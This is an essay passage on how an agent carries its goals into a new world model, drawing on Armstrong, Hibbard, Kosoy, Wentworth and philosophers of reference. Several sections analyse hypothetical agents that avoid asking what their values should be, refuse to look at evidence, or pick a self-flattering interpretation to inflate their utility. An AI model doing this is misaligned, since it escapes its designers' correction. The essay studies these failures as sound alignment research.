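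To change p, the agent needs a sensor that the old model covers. Suppose that, according to the old model, a light meter clicks with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.1 when it is off. The agent knows the lamp is in state 1, starts with p = 0.1, and doesn't yet know how often the meter clicks in that state. The meter actually clicks 90 per cent of the time in state 1. Each click multiplies the odds for the identity by 9, so two clicks raise them from 1:9 to 9:1, and p from 0.1 to 0.9. With the meter, the two agents that started with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 will soon agree.

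How much utility the agent should give up for readings depends on how many it can take. A single click would bring p only to 0.5, which is not enough to make waiting better than toggling, so one reading is worth nothing. Two readings are worth 0.072, because the agent gives two clicks a probability of 0.09, and in that case switching from toggling to waiting gains it 0.8. An agent that valued readings one at a time would give up nothing for the first, and would keep toggling even when two readings would have led it to wait.

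### An agent that picks its own map

So far, the agent has treated p as a fact about its beliefs. If it can influence p, it may have a motive to do so. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents that manipulate the process by which they learn their values. In his example, an agent is equally unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do as it is told, which is worth only 1 on average by its present, divided values, so it doesn't ask.

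The mistake is to judge future actions by present values, and it can also occur with the light meter. Suppose an agent with p = 0.1 already expects the meter to click 90 per cent of the time in state 1. It foresees that two readings would probably lead it to wait, and it now values waiting at 0.1. By its present values, taking the readings and acting on them is worth 0.25, compared with 0.9 for toggling at once, so it refuses to look at the meter.

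Judging actions by the values the agent will have at the time solves this problem but creates another. Suppose the cake agent already knows that the answer would be "cake", yet its values stay evenly divided until it asks. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong's remedy, "conservation of expected ethics", requires that for every utility function u, action a and fact h, the expected future probability that u is correct, given h and a, equals its present probability given h. An agent that knows what its values will become must therefore have those values already. The agent with the light meter would have to update at once, which is reasonable because only the identity gives state 1 a click rate of 0.9.

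An agent that can choose any map on the ridge breaks this condition. It can count whichever state the lamp is in as on, by picking the identity in state 1 and the swap in state 2. Its utility is then always 1, and it never has to do anything. Both maps predict every reading correctly, so nothing the agent observes can count against its choice.

The condition needs the phrase "given h". Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which state the lamp is in, and finds the two states and the two maps equally likely. Under the self-serving rule, the expected future probability of the identity map is 0.5, the same as now, so a condition on the overall average alone would permit the rule. But given that the lamp is in state 1, the rule raises that probability to 1, when it should have stayed at 0.5. Armstrong adds the conditional version because of a similar case, in which the agent expects to hear that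 whichever option is harder is the moral one.

An agent with a free choice for each new state can inflate its utility only to the top of the range that the data allow. For an agent that values fairness, that maximum is 1 if half of a machine's tosses are heads, but only 0.2 if 90 per cent are.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) shows that making utility depend on hidden variables in an agent's world model can give the agent good reason not to tamper with its sensors. In his example, the agent earns utility by matching a hidden variable, which it can infer correctly 99 per cent of the time with working sensors and 50 per cent of the time while it feeds itself false readings. This safeguard doesn't stop the lamp agent from choosing the map that gives it more utility, because accurate readings fit both maps equally well. Hibbard also notes that a description of a goal may match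 several variables in the learned model, and he treats this as a matter for the designers' assumptions. If the agent chooses among the matches, it can again favour the one that gives it more utility.

Hibbard describes Armstrong's problem as one case of an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. He argues that updates to the utility function should be part of how the agent works, not actions it selects to maximise utility. For a ridge, this suggests fixing the prior over maps before the agent knows which state it is in, and letting only Bayes' rule change it. If that prior doesn't depend on the agent's actions or state, the agent also meets Armstrong's condition, which he is otherwise unsure how to build into a general agent. The same precaution applies to a set of priors. If p can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, some priors support waiting and others support toggling,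 so an agent that could choose which prior to cite could justify either.

Armstrong instead removes the agent's motive to choose the flattering map. When its utility function changes, the agent receives a compensating constant that makes its expected utility the same as if the change had failed. Suppose a lamp agent with p = 0.5 adopts the identity map while in state 1. Waiting would now be worth 1 instead of 0.5, but the constant subtracts 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by switching. Armstrong admits that such an agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Compensation also leaves the agent indifferent between the flattering map and the others, so the designers still have to specify how it should choose.

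## Whether there is a correct translation to be found

Designers who have to tell an agent how to choose among maps that fit the data equally well may wonder whether one of them is correct, so that an agent whose prior favored another would be making a mistake. Some philosophers and AI researchers would say that no fact makes one map correct. Others think that something besides data settles the question, or that the agent shouldn't translate its goals at all.

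### A difference that no observation could show

There may be no further fact that would settle which translation is correct. If two correspondences agree about every possible observation, the difference between them may not be real, and the fault may lie with any utility function that depends on it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) develops this idea mathematically. It starts from a case much like the sealed lamp, in which two hypotheses call for different actions and no experiment can show which is right. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not the monster exists.

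Kosoy attaches rewards to "instrumental states", which differ only if some way of acting would give different probabilities of observations. In a finite model, an instrumental state amounts to a column of the test matrix W. She also requires a mixture of instrumental states to be worth the average of its parts, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery over them. For finite models, her reward functions are therefore the utilities in the predictive span. For single tosses, these include the chance of heads but not fairness.

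This differs from rewarding what the agent sees. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maker that shapes scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening a shutter shows the metal but ruins its shape, so the agent should mostly keep the shutter closed, even though it then can't see its paperclips. She proves that for every reward function of the kind she defines, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. De Blanc's objection that agents may manipulate a reward signal is weaker here, but the covered camera shows that it still partly applies.

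John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values depend on hidden variables in people's models of the world. For example, we want strangers to be happy even if we never meet them, and we care whether a smile is genuine. An AI that learned only how we rank pictures of possible worlds might conclude that we object to mass killings only when they appear in the news. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what the hidden variables correspond to in the world, or in another model, and what "correspond" means.

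Most of these examples concern things that someone happens not to see. Somebody could visit the strangers or find out what is behind the smile. If the model includes such tests, goals about these things can lie in the predictive span, and Kosoy's agent can pursue them. Wentworth's other example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing corresponds to that goal, which is a different problem from several things corresponding to it equally well. His argument works against an AI that only makes the world look good to us, but it doesn't show that anyone values a difference that is unobservable in principle.

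Kosoy's paper contains a better counterexample. A bodyguard robot may have to block bullets with its own body. If it observes nothing after its destruction, whether or not the person it protects survives, both outcomes are one instrumental state with one reward, so the robot has no incentive to make its sacrifice work. Kosoy says that allowing unobservable rewards would solve this easily but would lose guarantees that the agent can learn to act well.

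The person the robot protects can observe the outcome, so it matters whose observations we mean when we say that no observation could show a difference. If we mean only the agent's, the principle implies that the person's survival makes no real difference, which seems absurd. The principle is more plausible if we mean anyone's, but then it no longer covers the coin or the lamp, because whoever loads the machine can look at both faces of the coin and whoever opens the box can see the light.

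Keeping only the observable part of a goal doesn't always remove the need for a prior either. Suppose a coin in the new model lands heads half the time, tails 40 per cent of the time and on its edge 10 per cent of the time. The old model ruled out edges, so the chance of heads always equalled one minus the chance of tails. For the new coin, the chance of heads is 0.5, but one minus the chance of tails is 0.6. No φ fits this coin, and the old utility function doesn't determine which formula to keep. Kosoy discusses this problem of extending a reward function beyond its original model and suggests choosing the simplest extension or averaging over extensions with a simplicity prior, but leaves the question open.

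### Quine, Putnam and Newman

Philosophers argued long ago that evidence leaves the meanings of words open. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at a stage in its life. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings.

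Quine's problem of translation closely resembles the problem of choosing among correspondences that fit the data equally well. His linguist can match sentences about what is plainly visible, much as de Blanc's agent keeps its observations fixed. Translation manuals that fit everything speakers are disposed to say are like correspondences with the same Wφ. Quine even allows two manuals to translate the same sentence in ways that have opposite truth values, provided that no possible observation would lead speakers to accept either translation. "The lamp in state 1 is on" is such a sentence, because the identity map makes it true and the swap makes it false.

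But Quine thinks the problem affects every language, whereas an agent faces a ridge only if W lacks full column rank, and in de Blanc's corridor W has full column rank. Quine also concludes that there is no fact about which manual is right, even given every physical truth. Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had described only the ordinary situation in which data don't determine a theory. Chomsky's description seems to fit the lamp better, because there either is light in the box or there isn't, and the agent just lacks the data to tell which.

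Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), applies to any language with any amount of data. If we swap the objects in the world around, let each name refer to the object that replaces its usual referent, and adjust every predicate to match, every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam constructs a reading of "a cat is on a mat" in which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as under the usual reading.

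For the agent, rearranging the old states with a permutation P changes φ to Pφ. If we reinterpret everything, as Putnam does, the utility function changes too, from U to UP⁻¹. The translated utility is then

U' = UP⁻¹Pφ = Uφ

so the agent's behaviour stays the same. The ridge does more damage because φ changes while U stays fixed. Under the swap, "the lamp is on" becomes false in state 1, and the utility changes with it.

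Putnam can use any rearrangement because he also reinterprets the words for actions and causes. Critics reply that causal links fix what words refer to, but he calls this "just more theory", since the word "cause" needs interpreting too. De Blanc's agent can't reinterpret its actions this way, because a step to the left is something its body does, whatever anyone calls it. This leaves only the automorphisms as possible rearrangements, and the lamp has one while the corridor has none.

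In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that when we claim that some relation with a given structure exists among a set of things, we claim little more than that there are enough of them. For example, any four objects can be put in order, like the cells of a corridor, in 24 ways, and each ordering is a relation among them. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps from networks to algorithms is closely related to Newman's objection.

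Newman's objection is weaker against de Blanc's criterion, which specifies the relations that must match, namely the effects of each action and the observations in each state. Structure can then provide information about which states correspond, as it does in the corridor, but not about anything those relations leave open, such as which lamp state is which.

### Natural referents

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis replies that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. Building on a suggestion by Gary Merrill, he argues that a good interpretation must both make our theories true and, as far as possible, assign natural properties to our words. Being a cat, for example, is a fairly natural property, unlike being either a cat or a cherry. For Lewis, a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties.

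Every map on a ridge fits the data equally well, so the agent would choose between them by naturalness. Naturalness is then a prior like a simplicity prior, except that the world is supposed to determine the language in which the agent measures a map's length. Having the world determine the language would answer the objection that two languages can list the lamp's states in opposite orders and so favour opposite maps. But an agent has no obvious way to find out which language is right.

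Lewis's criterion may well settle some cases. Carbon-14 would probably count as carbon, because having six protons is a simpler property than having six protons and six neutrons. For the coin, the criterion might favour a single kind of coin over an even mixture of two kinds. But it can't distinguish the identity from the swap using only what the agent's models contain. Any description of state 1 in terms of the new model's transitions and observations also fits state 2, so both maps are equally natural.

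The usual reason to prefer natural properties is that they help with prediction. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, others probably do too, but the same inference fails for the category of things that are either copper or were bought on a Tuesday. Wentworth argues similarly that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. His later work on natural latents turns the idea into theorems. But the maps on a ridge all fit the data equally well, so prediction is no more a reason to prefer natural maps than it was to prefer simple ones.

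Lewis himself treats naturalness as part of what makes a word refer to something, so he wouldn't need this justification. But if the designers meant something unnatural, an agent that followed his theory would pursue the wrong thing.

A third justification is that people usually mean natural things. This seems to me a better guide for anyone choosing the prior, and the agent can check it on concepts whose translation the data settle. Suppose the more natural candidate was right in 19 of 20 such cases. If the agent started with all success rates equally likely, its probability that the more natural candidate is right in the next case is 20/22, or about 0.91. This assumes that the cases the data leave open resemble the ones they settle, which the agent can't check.

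### The prior as part of the values

Another option is to stop treating the prior as a belief. Suppose the lamp agent gives the identity a weight of 0.9 and values on at 1 and off at 0. Its translated utilities for states 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.1. A second agent is certain of the identity but values on at 0.9 and off at 0.1. It has the same translated utilities as the first, so the two agents always act alike if neither can learn more about the map.

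Economists know a general version of this as the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, considers someone who gives each state of the world s a probability p(s) and would receive x_s in that state. For any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero,

Σ_s p(s) u(x_s) = Σ_s q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] u(x_s)

Someone with probabilities q, and with utilities multiplied by p/q in each state, therefore makes the same choices as someone with probabilities p and the original utilities. For example, suppose the two states are that the identity is right and that the swap is right. Believing in the identity with probability 0.9 is then equivalent to giving each map probability 0.5, but caring 1.8 times as much about outcomes if the identity is right and 0.2 times as much if the swap is.

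According to Baccelli, most of the literature holds that choices can reveal someone's beliefs only if that person can influence which state of the world occurs. This condition fails when several correspondences fit the data equally well, because nothing the agent does can change what its designers meant by "on". Baccelli disagrees that such influence is necessary, and argues that the problem of inferring beliefs from choices is less severe for theories other than expected utility, but an agent that maximises expected utility faces the problem in its most severe form.

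Wei Dai goes further in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). He writes that a prior is supposed to express total ignorance, yet every prior contains some information, such as the choice of programming language in a simplicity prior. He leans towards the view that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities measure how much he cares about each. Arbitrary weights are then less of a problem, because people may have arbitrary values. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* likewise interprets a 90 per cent probability that a coin lands heads as caring nine times as much about the futures with heads as about those with tails.

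The philosophy of physics has a similar proposal. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* interprets probabilities as the degree to which a rational agent cares about each future branch. This makes more sense for branches than for maps, because the branches all exist. There is only one lamp, and giving the swap a weight doesn't mean that the swap is true somewhere.

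A reader of Dai's essay asked why not adopt a prior on which everything turns out well, if priors are only a matter of caring. One reply was that people judge such a change by the values they already have, which is also why they don't give everything infinite utility. The reader also recalled that wishing for things had ended in failure. This second check is missing on a ridge, because an agent that counts the lamp as on whatever state it is in will never be disappointed.

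David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, is reluctant to treat priors as mere taste. If a friend gives even odds that Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi thinks the friend is wrong in some important sense. He also doubts that any definition of probability works for every question. He thinks the cleanest may be one that uses bets on something we value for its own sake, such as a happy planet appearing far away. Under this definition, an event has a 10 per cent probability if you are indifferent between a planet that appears when the event occurs and one that appears with a 10 per cent chance.

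We can apply this definition to the lamp only if there is a fact about which state is "on", because the planet's appearance has to depend on that fact. If there is no such fact, the bet has no meaning, and 0.9 and 0.1 can only be utilities.

The two readings also have different consequences if the designers can tell the agent which state is "on". Suppose they identify the state correctly 95 per cent of the time. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to the identity should expect them to call state 1 "on" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86. If they do, its probability for the identity rises to 0.994. If the 0.9 is only a degree of concern, it implies nothing about what the designers will say, and their answer gives the agent no reason to change it.

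Treating the prior as part of the values may describe a finished agent well enough, but the designers still need to decide which prior to give it, and they can't use the agent's values to choose before it has any. An agent with a weight of 0.1 on the identity makes no mistake by its own standards, but if state 1 is in fact on, it will turn off a lamp that its designers wanted on. The weight should reflect evidence about what the designers meant, but where they never had a view, such as on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, they can simply choose.

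### Refusing to translate

An agent could avoid the problem by never leaving its old model. People discussing de Blanc's work have pointed out that an agent whose prior and utility function both refer to one model can't really abandon that model. It either becomes more confused or explains the new data in old terms, like the diamond maker that imagines a giant computer. Its utility function still applies without translation.

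The agent still needs a prior, however. Let b be its probabilities for the old states, so that Wb is its predicted probabilities for the tests. If v is a vector with Wv = 0 and Uv ≠ 0, then b and b + εv give the tests the same probabilities but give expected utilities that differ by εUv. Such a v exists exactly when the utility function is outside the predictive span, so if the agent refuses to translate, the expected utilities of those same functions depend on its prior.

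In the sealed lamp, for example, no reading changes the agent's probability that the lamp is on. The agent with p = 0.9 for the identity and q = 0.8 for state 1 expects 0.74 from waiting and 0.26 from toggling. A second agent that knows nothing about states 1 and 2, but starts out 74 per cent sure that the lamp is on, expects the same from each action. The second agent has no better evidence for its 74 per cent than the first has for its map.

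De Blanc suggests two other ways to avoid a later crisis. The designers could translate the utility function into many possible models before they switch the agent on, or they could specify one large model, give utilities for only some of its states, and let the agent generalise to the rest. The first option moves the choice of map earlier, and the second leaves it to how the agent generalises. One could also admit only new hypotheses that come with a map back to the old model. But two such hypotheses can have the same states and dynamics and differ only in the map, so the prior over hypotheses already contains a prior over maps.

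One response to Wentworth is that nobody should impose a translation from outside, because people have preferences about how their concepts are carried over. Someone whose ideas of honesty and duty rest on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors may have to think hard after learning that there are no ghosts, and wouldn't want an AI to settle the matter with a formula. On this view, an AI should learn both people's utility functions and the priors they would endorse on reflection. This loses little, because if people have good reason to trust the AI's model, their own priors should lead them to trust it.

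This seems the best approach when nothing in the new model corresponds to the old concept, since no φ can help there. It is also more specific than the general meta-preferences for smoothness or simplicity, because it depends on what particular people would want. But it explicitly relies on a prior, and reflection may not supply one. Someone who wants the sealed lamp on but knows no more about it than the agent does has no reason to favour state 1, however long they think. They could decide to treat the two states alike, or to leave the lamp alone until someone can open the box. Both preferences are reasonable, but neither shows which state is on.
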